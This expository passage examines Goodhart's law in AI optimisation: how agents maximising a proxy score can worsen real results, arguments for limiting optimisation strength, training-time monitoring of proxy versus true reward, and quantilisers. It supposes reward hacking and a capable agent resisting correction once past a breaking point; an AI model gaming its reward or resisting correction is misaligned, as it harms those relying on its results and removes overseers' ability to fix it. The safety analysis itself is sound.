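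Competition also doesn't always reward V. If customers or investors can see only the measured score, an agent that maximises that score will look better even when its real results are worse. And if the harm falls mainly on other people, a developer has less reason to accept the kind of loss that Karwowski and colleagues measured. A limit that is good for everyone may therefore require a law or an agreement between developers.

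### A breaking point that nobody can find in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on how strongly it optimises. They point out that training never finds the model that best satisfies its objective, because network capacity, data and computing power are all limited, and that the objective is itself only a proxy for what developers want. Drawing on the theorems of El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, they say the effect of strong optimisation depends mainly on whether the gap between proxy and goal has a heavier-tailed distribution than the goal.

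Nobody can write the goal mathematically, so in their view nobody can know these tails or predict where optimisation will become harmful. They think harm is a plausible default because a proxy for complex human preferences omits so much. They also expect a capable agent past that point to resist correction, which would make the mistake irreversible. So they want developers to stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin, or to restrict their models' capacity.

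An imperfect proxy doesn't have to become harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount everywhere never does, and in the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, V never fell in about four cases out of five. Maier and colleagues describe a middle case in which further optimisation is useless but not harmful. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, so calling harm the default is a judgement that the theorems don't prove.

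Developers can also measure a goal that they can't write down by having people judge samples of an agent's work. Gao and colleagues used results from up to 1,000 candidates to predict the curve up to 60,000. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward during training, where a drift from near 1 towards zero is a warning. It also tracks how far gains in the proxy exceed gains in the true reward, using the first tenth of training to set the expected ratio. These methods need a supply of true rewards, and the ratio method also assumes that nothing goes wrong in that first tenth.

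Monitoring of this kind detects the utility model's breaking point only as training passes it. That is good enough for a chatbot, because developers can go back to an earlier version. The argument for a limit on optimisation is strongest when passing that point once means losing control, because monitoring would then come too late.

But the argument doesn't determine where the limit should be. If designers can't tell how much optimisation would make the utility model fail, they can't know that a given safety margin is wide enough. Banning optimisation would avoid the problem, but limited optimisation can be better than none. Restricting capacity could make things worse if it applies to the utility model, since it took more search to make larger reward models fail in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

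Developers should have evidence that an increase in optimisation is safe before they make it. Suppose the next increase brings a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it isn't. It is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.1%. Not knowing how much optimisation would make the utility model fail is no reason to think the chance is that low.

A quantiliser comes closest to the limit that Maier and colleagues want, because designers can set q without knowing where U fails. But they need to know how often the base policy causes disasters. If it causes one disaster in every ten million decisions, a 0.01-quantiliser could cause one in every 100,000. A system making a million decisions a day could then cause ten disasters a day.
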